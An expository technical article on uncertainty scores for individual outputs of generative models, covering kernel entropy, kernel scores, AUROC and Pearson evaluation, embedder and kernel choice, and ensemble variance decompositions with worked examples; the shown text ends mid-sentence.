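# Uncertainty scores for individual outputs of generative models, and how well they predict each output's loss

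## What an uncertainty score for one output is, and how it is tested

An uncertainty score is a number that estimates how likely one output of a generative model is to be bad. A generative model is a program that has learned from examples to write text, draw pictures or produce speech, and its bad outputs often look as fluent as its good ones. A higher score means the output is expected to be worse. The score can be computed without knowing the correct answer. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, describe predictive uncertainty as an informal idea that relates to a model's error "without requiring access to target outcomes". They say a score can be checked by computing it for many outputs whose correct answers are known and seeing whether it rises with the error.

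### Samples and losses

For a given input (a question, a digit to draw, a sentence to read aloud) a generative model assigns a probability to every output it could produce. This assignment is its predictive distribution. A language model builds it up one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the decoding program picks one and appends it to the text, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

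$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_t p(s_t \mid s_{<t}, x)$$

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it returns the same text every time. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so one question can produce different answers. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the language model Gemma 3 27B was asked who voiced Gomez in the Hanna-Barbera cartoons based on *The Addams Family*. The model consistently gave the correct answer, John Astin, under greedy decoding, but sometimes answered Ted Cassidy under random sampling.

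Users often have only sampled outputs, which are several outputs drawn independently from a model for the same input. Diffusion models, which generate images, usually don't provide a probability for each picture, and the companies behind closed language models may not reveal their models' probabilities. Gruber and Buettner therefore built their method on samples alone. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers per question, changing only the random seed. They drew one more at a low temperature, a setting that favours the most likely tokens. They treated this extra answer as the model's best and graded only that one.

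Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France and draws four outputs: "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital Paris" and "Lyon". All four strings differ, but the first three have the same meaning.

The per-output loss is how bad one output is when one compares it with a reference or asks a judge. It can be continuous, like the distance between a synthetic voice clip and a real recording, or binary, with 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. With "Paris" as the reference, the four answers have losses 0, 0, 0 and 1. (Some rule has to decide that "It's Paris" matches "Paris". This rule is the correctness function, and the choice of it affects the results.)

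The loss is what matters, but users can't compute it in real use because they don't have the reference. The score stands in for it. A system can withhold an answer with a high score or send it to a person. It can also draw several answers and keep the one with the lowest score. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scores for language models, adds other uses: asking the user to clarify the question, checking an answer against the documents supplied with it, and reviewing the model's reasoning.

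Withholding the most uncertain answers can greatly improve accuracy on the rest. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) tested the 13-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model answered about 62% of all the questions correctly, and around 90% of the half with the lowest uncertainty. LLaMA is old by now, but the trade-off is the same for any model: it gives fewer answers, and a larger share of them are correct.

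### Scores for a question and scores for an answer

Lin and colleagues distinguish two things that "the uncertainty of an output" can mean. They write $U(x)$ for a quantity that depends only on the input $x$, and $C(x,s)$ for one that also depends on a particular output $s$. Suppose a model predicts a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The variance is a $U(x)$ because it describes the prediction as a whole. For a particular value $y$, the quantity $-|y-\mu|/\sigma$ is a $C(x,y)$, and it is highest when $y$ equals $\mu$. They call $C$ a confidence. Higher values mean less uncertainty, so flipping its sign gives an uncertainty score.

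One of their pairs of measures can be worked out for the four answers about France. Let two answers have similarity 1 if they mean the same and 0 if they do not. The confidence of an answer is its average similarity to all four answers, including itself, so each "Paris" answer gets 3/4 and "Lyon" gets 1/4. The uncertainty of the question is the average dissimilarity over all 16 ordered pairs, which is 6/16, or 0.375. This value shows that answers to the question vary, but it is the same for all four answers, so it can't be used to choose between "Paris" and "Lyon".

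Two of the best-known scores are question-level. Kernel entropy is minus the average similarity between pairs of sampled outputs. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Each gives one number per input, which can help decide whether to withhold an answer or call in a person but cannot, on its own, identify the best of several answers to the same question.

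Lin and colleagues call it problematic to predict whether a particular answer is correct from a question-level score, $U(x)$, and they have some evidence. They drew twenty answers to each question, discarded the answers with the worst scores step by step, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers over all the steps. Answer-specific scores used to predict the correctness of each answer generally did better than question-level scores used to predict the average correctness of all twenty. A purely question-level score did no better at predicting the correctness of each answer than at predicting the average, reaching 85.0 out of 100 on both tasks on TriviaQA with LLaMA.

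They also report that for LLaMA on Natural Questions, a harder set, a perfect question-level score would reach 47.7 and a perfect answer-level score 57.7, against 23.6 for random rejection. Any score that is the same for every answer to a question therefore falls at least ten points short of the best possible result. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the two perfect scores would reach 99.1 and 99.2. So the objection matters when a model's answers to one question differ in quality, but matters very little when the model is nearly always right.

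Question-level scores also remain in use because many systems show only one answer per question, and many experiments grade only one, as Farquhar and colleagues did. Each question then supplies one score and one loss, so the test works without any adjustment. But the score still describes the question, so it would be the same whether the answer shown was "Lyon" or "Paris".

A high score can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and remains after more training, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data or a better model. Lin and colleagues illustrate the aleatoric kind with the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible answers, because the game that closed the 2017 season took place in February 2018. Liang and colleagues point out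 that the boundary between the two kinds is not fixed, since uncertainty that looks irreducible with one set of measurements may disappear with additional ones. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Farquhar and colleagues try to separate the two kinds, so a spread over two acceptable answers raises their scores just as ignorance does.

### The test

Gruber and Buettner require of a meaningful uncertainty measure that it predict the loss of the individual output. They judge this by the Pearson correlation when the loss is continuous and by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) when it is binary. Take $n$ outputs with scores $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, and let $\bar u$ and $\bar\ell$ be the averages. The Pearson correlation is

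$$r = \frac{\sum_{i}(u_i-\bar u)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(u_i-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i}(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between score and loss runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that score and loss lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

For a binary loss, let $W$ be the set of wrong outputs and $R$ the set of correct ones. AUROC is the probability that a random wrong output has a higher score than a random correct one, with ties counting half:

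$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|R|}\sum_{i\in W}\sum_{j\in R}\Big(\mathbf 1[u_i>u_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[u_i=u_j]\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Here are five invented outputs, each answering a different question. The scores are negative, as kernel entropy would be with ordinary similarities. A score of −0.9 means that the samples for that question nearly agreed.

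| Output | Score | Continuous loss | Binary loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 (correct) |
| B | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0 (correct) |
| C | −0.7 | 0.6 | 1 (wrong) |
| D | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 (correct) |
| E | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1 (wrong) |

With the continuous losses, the numerator of the Pearson formula is 0.210 and the denominator is about 0.268, so $r$ is about 0.78. AUROC only requires counting pairs of one wrong and one correct output. Two wrong outputs and three correct ones make six pairs. Output E scores higher than all three correct outputs, and output C scores higher than A and B but lower than D. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, and AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

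The name AUROC comes from an equivalent construction, which is closer to how one would use the score. A threshold flags every output that scores above it. As the threshold is gradually lowered, a curve plots the share of wrong outputs flagged against the share of correct outputs flagged. In the example, the curve climbs to 1/2 when the threshold passes E, moves right to 1/3 at D, climbs to 1 at C and then runs along the top. The area under it is again 5/6. AUROC summarizes all possible thresholds at once, which makes it convenient for comparing scores but less so for choosing a single threshold.

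An AUROC of 0.83 means that, if we pick one correct and one wrong output at random, the wrong one has the higher uncertainty score 83% of the time, counting ties as half. It doesn't mean that 83% of the outputs are correct, or that a flag is right 83% of the time. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1, though a question-level score may not be able to reach 1 if one question yields both correct and wrong answers.

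AUROC can also fall below 0.5. Taparia and colleagues scored Gemma 3 27B on school mathematics problems by how much its answers varied when they rephrased the question, and found an AUROC of 0.334, meaning that wrong answers tended to have lower scores than right ones. Flipping the sign of the score would have raised the AUROC to about 0.67, but they would have had to grade some answers first to know that it needed flipping. Similarly, a strong negative Pearson correlation makes the loss quite predictable from the score, but a user who assumes that low scores mean low loss will keep the worst outputs.

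### Ranking and calibration

Both measures leave open whether a score can serve as a probability. A score that does is calibrated: among the outputs to which it assigns a 30% chance of error, about 30% are wrong. If one halves every score, the order stays the same and so does AUROC, but a score that was calibrated before is now far too low. Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a constant score. Two of the five outputs in the table are wrong, so give each of them the score 0.4. The average prediction matches the error rate exactly and the calibration error is zero. Yet every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 and the score is useless for deciding which output to check. (The half credit for ties matters here. Taparia and colleagues print the formula without it, and taken literally their version would give this constant score an AUROC of 0, as though it ranked every pair backwards.)

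A score can also rank outputs well but be badly calibrated, or not be a probability at all, such as a kernel entropy of −0.7. To compute a calibration error, one must first map the scores onto the range from 0 to 1, and the result depends partly on the mapping. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares many scores for language models on both ranking and calibration. When the models answered without written reasoning, only two of the four best methods for ranking were also among the four best for calibration.

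Lin and colleagues address ranking first, because one can recalibrate a score that orders outputs well. The field has mostly done the same. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested scores against correctness, and 81 of those reported only ranking measures. Ranking is enough for a team that checks the most uncertain 5% of its outputs by hand. But a team that must weigh the harm from an error against the effort of a check also needs the probability that an output is wrong, which AUROC does not provide.

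## Kernel entropy: spread among samples from one model

Because kernel entropy needs only sampled outputs, Gruber and Buettner can use one procedure for image generators, speech synthesizers and language models. The steps are:

1. Draw $n$ outputs $a_1,\dots,a_n$ from the model for the same input, each independently of the others.
2. If the raw outputs are hard to compare, convert each one to a vector with an embedder, a model that places outputs with similar meanings close together.
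3. Compute the kernel $k(a_i,a_j)$, a number that expresses how similar two outputs are, for every pair.
4. Average the similarities over all pairs of two different samples.
5. Put a minus sign in front of the average.

As a formula, the estimate is

$$\widehat{H}_k = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i} k(a_i,a_j)$$

The double sum contains each pair twice, once in each order, and so has $n(n-1)$ terms.

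In the earlier example, three of the four answers about the capital of France were versions of "Paris" and one was "Lyon". If any two of the Paris answers have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to "Lyon", then three of the six pairs have similarity 0.9 and three have 0.3. The average is 0.6, so kernel entropy is −0.6. If the fourth answer had also been a version of "Paris", all six similarities would have been 0.9, and kernel entropy would have been −0.9, which is lower because the answers agree more.

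The simplest kernel is an exact match, which is 1 when two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, two independent draws both give it with probability $p_i^2$, so they match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. Kernel entropy with this kernel therefore estimates $-\sum_i p_i^2$. Among the four answers, if we count those with the same meaning as the same, three of the six pairs match and kernel entropy is −0.5. If we compare the raw strings instead, no two answers match and kernel entropy is 0, its highest possible value with this kernel. A good embedder avoids this by placing paraphrases close together.

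### Why self-pairs stay out

The true kernel entropy is $-\|P\|_k^2$, where $\|P\|_k^2$ is the expected similarity of two independent draws from the model's predictive distribution $P$. Any two different samples are independent draws, so the average similarity over all such pairs has expected value $\|P\|_k^2$, and the estimate is unbiased. The average excludes pairs of a sample with itself because their similarity is 1 under most kernels, however varied the model's outputs are.

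Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 3/4 and "Lyon" with probability 1/4. With the exact-match kernel, $\|P\|_k^2$ is 9/16 + 1/16, or 0.625. If the average over pairs of samples included self-pairs, its expected value would be about 0.72 with four samples and 0.81 with two, so the model would look more consistent with fewer samples.

Including self-pairs, which compare a sample with itself, matters most when the number of samples differs between inputs. If every input gets the same number, and the kernel gives every output a similarity of 1 with itself, self-pairs only shift and rescale the scores, so the Pearson correlation and AUROC stay the same.

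### The kernel score, a loss built from the same kernel

Kernel entropy belongs to a loss called the kernel score, which compares a predictive distribution $P$ with one reference output $y$:

$$S_k(P,y) = \|P\|_k^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(\hat Y,y)\big]$$

Here $\hat Y$ is a random output of the model. The first term penalizes outputs that resemble each other, and the second rewards outputs that resemble the reference. To estimate the score from samples, one uses the average similarity over distinct pairs of samples for the first term and the average similarity to the reference for the second.

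The kernel must be positive semi-definite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j} c_i\,k(x_i,x_j)\,c_j$ is nonnegative for all outputs $x_i$ and weights $c_i$. This guarantees that the kernel equals an inner product in some vector space. Some sensible similarity measures fail this condition. For example, a judge model that scores pairs of answers 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise might match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. With weights 1, −1 and 1, the sum is then −1. Averaging such similarities may still give a useful score, but the results below no longer apply.

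Now let the reference $Y$ come from a distribution $Q$, such as all the ways in which people write the digit 3. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, MMD², measures how far apart $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}_k^2(P,Q) = \|P\|_k^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(\hat Y,Y)\big] + \|Q\|_k^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[S_k(P,Y)\big] + \|Q\|_k^2$$

In the kernel's vector space, each distribution has a mean vector, and MMD² is the squared distance between the two means. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero when $P$ equals $Q$. Since $\|Q\|_k^2$ doesn't depend on the model, the expected kernel score is also lowest when $P$ equals $Q$. The main practical difference is that MMD² needs several references and the kernel score needs only one. Gruber and Buettner point out that MMD² therefore can't be used on question-answering data with one reference answer per question.

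When $P = Q$, MMD² is zero and the expected kernel score is $-\|Q\|_k^2$, which is the kernel entropy. So if a model's distribution matches the true one, its kernel entropy equals its expected loss. We can compute the kernel entropy without a reference.

The exact-match kernel gives a case that is easy to check by hand. Adding 1 to the kernel score then produces the Brier score, a standard loss for classification and for probability forecasts of the weather:

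$$S_k(P,y)+1 = \sum_i \big(P_i-\mathbf 1[i=y]\big)^2$$

For the model that answers "Paris" with probability 3/4, the Brier score is 0.125 when the reference is "Paris" and 1.125 when it is "Lyon". If the reference were "Paris" three-quarters of the time, the average score would be 0.375. Subtracting 1 gives −0.625, which equals the kernel entropy.

### When kernel entropy should track the loss

A question about a capital city has only one correct answer, so a model that splits its answers 3 to 1 doesn't match the true distribution. The definitions show how much this matters:

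$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_k(P,Y)\big] = -\|P\|_k^2 + 2\Big(\|P\|_k^2-\mathbb{E}\big[k(\hat Y,Y)\big]\Big)$$

The first term on the right is kernel entropy. The bracketed term is how much more the model's outputs resemble each other than they resemble correct outputs. If it is zero, kernel entropy equals the expected loss.

The bracket is large when a model repeats the same mistake. With the exact-match kernel, a model that always answers "Lyon" and a model that always answers "Paris" both have a kernel entropy of −1, the lowest possible value. If the correct answer is "Paris", the kernel score is 1, the worst possible, for the model that answers "Lyon" and −1 for the model that answers "Paris".

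The average kernel score can equal the kernel entropy even if the model doesn't match the true distribution on every question. Gruber's doctoral thesis, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), uses a general form of calibration in which the correct outputs follow $P$ among all inputs for which the model predicts the distribution $P$. The average kernel score over those inputs then equals the kernel entropy of $P$. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 3/4 and another with probability 1/4 on each of 1,000 questions. If the more probable answer is correct for 750 of them and the other for 250, the average Brier score is again 0.375, even though each question has a single correct answer.

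I think this is the best theoretical reason to expect kernel entropy to track the loss, but it assumes calibration and concerns averages. Gruber writes that the strong empirical results lack a theoretical explanation, and that performance guarantees would require one. He suspects that the nearly linear relation between kernel entropy and the kernel score for images and speech is no coincidence, but leaves the conditions under which it holds to future research.

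The loss can even fall as kernel entropy rises, because the kernel score contains $+\|P\|_k^2$, while kernel entropy is $-\|P\|_k^2$. If two inputs have the same average similarity between samples and reference, the one with the higher kernel entropy has the lower loss. The loss rises with kernel entropy only if this similarity falls by more than half of the increase in kernel entropy. In Gruber and Buettner's speech experiments, the relation was strong but negative, because the model's outputs varied less for the sentences it had fitted badly.

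For text, the loss is usually a right-or-wrong label rather than a kernel score, so the equality between kernel entropy and expected loss doesn't directly apply. Whether kernel entropy predicts these labels has to be tested empirically.

### Other losses and their entropies

A proper score is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true distribution. Gruber's thesis builds its framework on the fact that every proper score, kernel-based or not, has an entropy and a divergence. The entropy is the expected loss of a perfect prediction, and the divergence is the extra loss from predicting $P$ when the truth is $Q$. The expected loss is the sum of the two. In the table, $\mu_P$ is the mean vector of $P$ in the kernel's vector space, and $\phi(y)$ is the vector for the output $y$.

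| Proper score | Loss $S(P,y)$ | Entropy $H(Q)$ | Divergence $D(P,Q)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier (shifted by 1) | $\sum_i P_i^2-2P_y$ | $-\sum_i Q_i^2$ | $\sum_i (P_i-Q_i)^2$ |
| Log | $-\log P_y$ | $-\sum_i Q_i\log Q_i$ | $\sum_i Q_i\log(Q_i/P_i)$ |
| Kernel | $\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2-2\langle\mu_P,\phi(y)\rangle$ | $-\lVert\mu_Q\rVert^2$ | $\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2$ |

The log score leads to Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty for a list of probabilities. But computing the log score requires the probability that the model assigned to the reference, whereas the kernel score requires only samples.

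In this framework, choosing a loss determines the uncertainty score. Gruber presents this as an alternative to designing a new score for every task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) similarly derives uncertainty estimates for models that predict numbers from several proper scores, including the continuous ranked probability score.

Gruber interprets the entropy of a model's prediction as the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between separately trained models (the distributional variance) as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The first interpretation is wrong when a language model's answers vary only because it hasn't learned the correct one.

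Some papers use the name "kernel entropy" for a different quantity, the von Neumann entropy. It is computed by scaling the matrix of all pairwise similarities so that its diagonal sums to 1, then applying Shannon's formula to the eigenvalues. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses the heading "Kernel Entropy Uncertainty" for a von Neumann entropy proposed by Nikitin and colleagues, and *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) computes one from a graph that connects answers with similar embeddings. For the four answers about France and the exact-match kernel, the eigenvalues are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, so the von Neumann entropy is about 0.56, whereas kernel entropy as defined here is −0.5.

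### Choosing the kernel

Gruber and Buettner compared four kernels on embedded answers to questions. In the table, $\gamma$, $c$ and $p$ are constants that the user sets.

| Kernel | Similarity of vectors $x$ and $y$ | Result on text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2)$ | The authors' main choice |
| Cosine | $\langle x,y\rangle/(\lVert x\rVert_2\lVert y\rVert_2)$ | Nearly equal to RBF |
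| Polynomial | $(\gamma\langle x,y\rangle+c)^p$ | Nearly equal to RBF |
| Laplacian | $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert_1)$ | Often worse |

They found it surprising that cosine similarity had no advantage, since their embedder's developers had trained it with cosine similarity. Part of the explanation may be geometric. If all vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the RBF kernel and cosine similarity rank all pairs in the same order. With a small $\gamma$, the RBF kernel is also almost linear in cosine similarity, so the two kernel entropies rank questions in nearly the same way. The Laplacian kernel uses the sum of absolute coordinate differences, which cosine similarity doesn't determine.

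In theory, the RBF kernel has an advantage because cosine similarity can miss differences between distributions. Suppose one model's answer vectors are split evenly between north and south, and another's between east and west. Both have a mean of zero, so MMD² with cosine similarity is zero even though the models never give the same answer. A kernel score is *strictly* proper when only the true distribution reaches the lowest expected loss. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, note that no general test for strictness was available, and they work out which kernels give strictly proper scores on several kinds of space, including spheres, where embeddings of length 1 lie. But the near-tie on text suggests that strictness makes little difference to the ranking of answers there.

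The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If it is very large, even paraphrases have a similarity near zero, so almost every question looks maximally uncertain. A very small $\gamma$ puts all scores just above −1, though their order still follows the average squared distance between samples. One common rule, which Gruber uses in a separate study of image generators, sets $\gamma$ to the inverse of the median distance between training examples.

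For images of handwritten digits, Gruber and Buettner compared the raw pixels and set $\gamma$ according to the number of pixels. Replacing the RBF kernel with a Laplacian or polynomial one changed their findings only slightly. The kernel mattered more for audio, because a speech recording is a vector that often has more than 100,000 entries, and the RBF kernel works poorly in so many dimensions. They therefore preferred the Laplacian kernel for audio, although it often did worse on embedded text. The RBF curves were indeed more erratic. They padded shorter recordings with zeros and scaled $\gamma$ by the length of the longest recording generated for the sentence.

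### Choosing the embedder

Gruber and Buettner conclude that the embedder matters much more than the kernel, and recommend focusing on improving the embedder. They tried five embedders, which produce vectors of 384 to 1,024 numbers. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, all five performed about equally well. On TriviaQA, two small MiniLM embedders did better than the other three.

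The authors suspect that MiniLM did well because its training data included the TriviaQA training set, which they acknowledge makes the comparison with other uncertainty scores unfair. They also think this suggests that training an embedder on the task could improve the scores. But a third embedder, all-mpnet-base-v2, had seen the same data and they do not report a similar advantage for it, so exposure to TriviaQA is probably not the whole explanation. They describe the differences between embedders as not substantial on either dataset. I would take this to show only that any reasonable embedder works, and that the choice among the three better kernels matters even less.

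A poor embedder can still make kernel entropy misleading. Suppose it gave "Lyon" a similarity of 0.8 to each Paris answer, because both are French cities. Kernel entropy for the four answers would be −0.85, barely above the −0.9 for full agreement. A question that the model answered with the same correct answer in four very different wordings could easily score higher. An embedder is worth testing on a few known paraphrases and contradictions before relying on it.

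### Text without an embedder

Some languages lack a good embedder, and some generated sequences are not in a human language at all. For such cases Gruber and Buettner use a contiguous-subsequence kernel, which counts the runs of $t$ consecutive tokens that two sequences share. For sequences $x$ and $y$ of lengths $l$ and $l'$,

$$k_t(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{l-t+1}\;\sum_{j=1}^{l'-t+1}\mathbf 1\big[x_{i:i+t-1}=y_{j:j+t-1}\big]$$

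$$k_{\mathrm{CS}}(x,y)=\frac{k_t(x,y)}{\sqrt{k_t(x,x)\,k_t(y,y)}}$$

The division keeps the similarity between 0 and 1, so long answers don't look similar merely because they contain more runs. With $t=2$ and whole words as tokens, "Paris is the capital" and "the capital is Paris" each contain three runs and share only "the capital", so their similarity is 1/3.

The authors chose $t=2$ based on earlier work because they had no separate data for tuning it, and they expect tuning could improve the results. The kernel did worse than an embedder but was competitive with other scores for text.

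This kernel compares wording rather than meaning, which is a serious weakness for short answers. "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" share no two-word sequence, so their similarity is 0. The one-word answer "Paris" has no two-word sequences at all, so the denominator is zero. One-word answers therefore need a separate rule, such as falling back on $t=1$.

### How many samples, and what they cost

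Kernel entropy needs at least two samples because it is computed from pairs. Gruber and Buettner drew 10 answers per question on TriviaQA and 20 on CoQA. When they varied the number of answers from OPT-13b, a 13-billion-parameter language model from 2022, AUROC on CoQA rose with every increase.

Few samples give a coarse score. With four samples and the exact-match kernel, kernel entropy can take only five values: −1, −1/2, −1/3, −1/6 and 0. The model that answers "Paris" with probability 3/4 gives the same answer all four times in about 32% of attempts, and then looks perfectly certain. The standard deviation of its estimated kernel entropy is about 0.27 with four samples, 0.15 with ten and 0.10 with twenty. Halving the standard deviation takes roughly four times as many samples.

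Generating the samples usually takes most of the compute. At 20 answers for each of the 7,983 CoQA test questions, the experiment required about 160,000 generated answers per model. Comparing the answers to a question takes little compute, because 20 answers form only 190 pairs and each similarity is between two short vectors. An application that normally shows one answer would have to generate many times as much text to report a kernel entropy with it.

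The method requires independent samples, but not the model's probabilities, its weights or a second model trained on the same task. Ten answers requested in a single reply are not independent, because the model conditions each answer on the earlier ones. Beam search, which keeps the most likely texts, returns different strings by design and can exaggerate the spread. A cache that returns a stored answer reduces the spread and makes the model look certain.

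The sampling temperature also changes the score. Gruber and Buettner used a temperature of 0.5 for their text experiments, which squares the probabilities of the possible next tokens and rescales them to sum to 1. If "Paris" and "Lyon" are single tokens with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, these become 9/10 and 1/10. With the exact-match kernel, kernel entropy then falls from −0.625 to −0.82 for the same model. Scores can therefore be compared with each other, or with a tuned threshold, only if the temperature is the same.

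## Spread across an ensemble of models

A model that always answers "Lyon" when asked for France's capital has the lowest possible kernel entropy. If a second model, trained in the same way but from different random starting weights, always answers "Paris", at least one of them must be wrong, because the question has only one correct answer. Comparing the models reveals this without a reference answer. With an ensemble, which is a set of models for the same task, we can measure the disagreement between models as well as the randomness within each one.

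This measure is the distributional variance. Training involves chance, such as which examples are in the training data and which weights the model starts from, so the predictive distribution $\hat P$ of a trained model is itself random. In the kernel's vector space, each trained model has a mean vector, and the distributional variance is the expected squared distance of these vectors from their common average. Gruber and Buettner write it as

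$$\mathrm{Var}_k(\hat P)=\mathbb E\big[\|\hat P-\mathbb E[\hat P]\|_k^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[\|\hat P\|_k^2\big]-\big\|\mathbb E[\hat P]\big\|_k^2$$

Here $\mathbb E[\hat P]$ is the distribution we get by picking a trained model at random and drawing one output from it. Rearranging the formula connects it to kernel entropy:

$$-\big\|\mathbb E[\hat P]\big\|_k^2=\mathbb E\big[-\|\hat P\|_k^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}_k(\hat P)$$

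The kernel entropy of the mixture is the average kernel entropy of the individual models plus their disagreement. If half of all training runs produce the "Paris" model and half the "Lyon" model, the exact-match kernel gives −0.5 for the mixture, −1 for each model and 0.5 for the disagreement.

### Noise, bias and variance

Distributional variance is also one of the three parts of the expected loss. If the correct outputs follow a distribution $Q$, Gruber and Buettner prove that

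$$\mathbb E\big[S_k(\hat P,Y)\big]=\underbrace{-\|Q\|_k^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big\|\mathbb E[\hat P]-Q\big\|_k^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_k(\hat P)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The noise is the kernel entropy of the correct outputs, and no model's expected loss can be lower. The bias is the squared distance between the mixture of all models and the distribution of correct outputs. In the table, the correct answer is always "Paris" and the kernel is exact match.

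| What training produces | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected kernel score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always a model that answers "Paris" | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A "Paris" model or a "Lyon" model, equally often | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always a model that gives each answer half the time | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Always a model that answers "Lyon" | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Noise and bias depend on $Q$, so only the variance can serve as an uncertainty score. The last row has the highest loss but zero variance, because every model makes the same mistake. An ensemble therefore helps detect confident errors only if its members do not all share them.

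Ueda and Nakano found a decomposition of this kind for squared error in 1996. For the average $\hat P^{(n)}$ of $n$ models that each predict a number, they showed that

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat P^{(n)}-Y)^2\big]=\mathbb V(Y)+\big(\mathbb E[\hat P]-\mathbb E[Y]\big)^2+\frac1n\mathbb V(\hat P)+\frac{n-1}{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat P,\hat P')$$

where $\mathbb V$ is the ordinary variance and $\hat P'$ is a second member of the ensemble. Gruber and Buettner's theorem includes this result for two-class problems, because the Brier score with two classes is twice a squared error.

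### Estimating disagreement from samples

The estimator has two stages: obtain $n$ models, then draw $m$ outputs from each for the same input. (In the formula for kernel entropy, $n$ was the number of outputs.) If $X_{ij}$ is output $j$ of model $i$, the estimate is the average similarity within each model's outputs minus the average similarity between outputs of different models:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_k=\frac{1}{nm(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq t}k(X_{ij},X_{it})-\frac{1}{n(n-1)m^2}\sum_{i\neq s}\sum_{j,t=1}^{m}k(X_{ij},X_{st})$$

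Suppose model A answers "Paris" twice and model B answers "Lyon" twice. With the exact-match kernel, the similarity is 1 within each model and 0 between them, so the estimate is 1. If "Paris" models and "Lyon" models are equally common, the true variance is 0.5. Two models drawn at random disagree half the time, which gives an estimate of 1, and agree half the time, which gives 0, so the estimate is right on average.

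Now suppose each model answers "Paris" once and "Lyon" once. Neither model's two outputs match, so the similarity within models is 0. Two of the four pairs between models match, so the similarity between models is 0.5. The estimate is −0.5, although a variance cannot be negative.

If both models truly give each answer half the time, the true value is 0. Repeating the experiment would then give −0.5 in a quarter of cases, 1 in an eighth and 0 in the rest. These estimates average to 0, but one in eight gives two identical models the largest possible difference. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would make the average too high. The estimator leaves out pairs of an output with itself, for the same reason as with kernel entropy. Including them would prevent negative values, but the average in this example would be 0.25.

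When nothing is known in advance, Gruber and Buettner recommend $m\geq n\geq 10$, which means at least 100 outputs per input. The error of the estimate vanishes only as the number of models grows, because a few models are a small sample of what training could produce, however many outputs each one generates. But when there are few models and few outputs per model, generating more outputs from each model can still reduce the noise considerably, as they found in a simulation with 32 image generators.

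### Members that resemble each other

For kernel scores, averaging $n$ models changes the variance just as it does in Ueda and Nakano's formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}_k(\hat P^{(n)})=\frac1n\mathrm{Var}_k(\hat P_1)+\frac{n-1}{n}\mathrm{Cov}_k(\hat P_1,\hat P_2)$$

The distributional covariance $\mathrm{Cov}_k$ is the expected inner product of two members' deviations from the common average. It is zero if the members are independent, in which case averaging $n$ of them divides the variance by $n$. For identical copies, it equals the variance, and averaging doesn't reduce the variance at all. Gruber notes that proofs of the benefit of averaging often assume uncorrelated members, which is frequently false in practice.

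Gruber and Buettner work through a case with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during a single training run. They trained image generators on 20 sets of handwritten digits for 40 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. To estimate the covariance between two epochs, their method takes the average similarity between outputs of the same run at those epochs and subtracts the average similarity between outputs of different runs. From epoch 20 onwards, the variance was about 0.0052 and the covariance between epochs about 0.0049. The expected loss of an ensemble of $n$ checkpoints is therefore lower than that of a single checkpoint by

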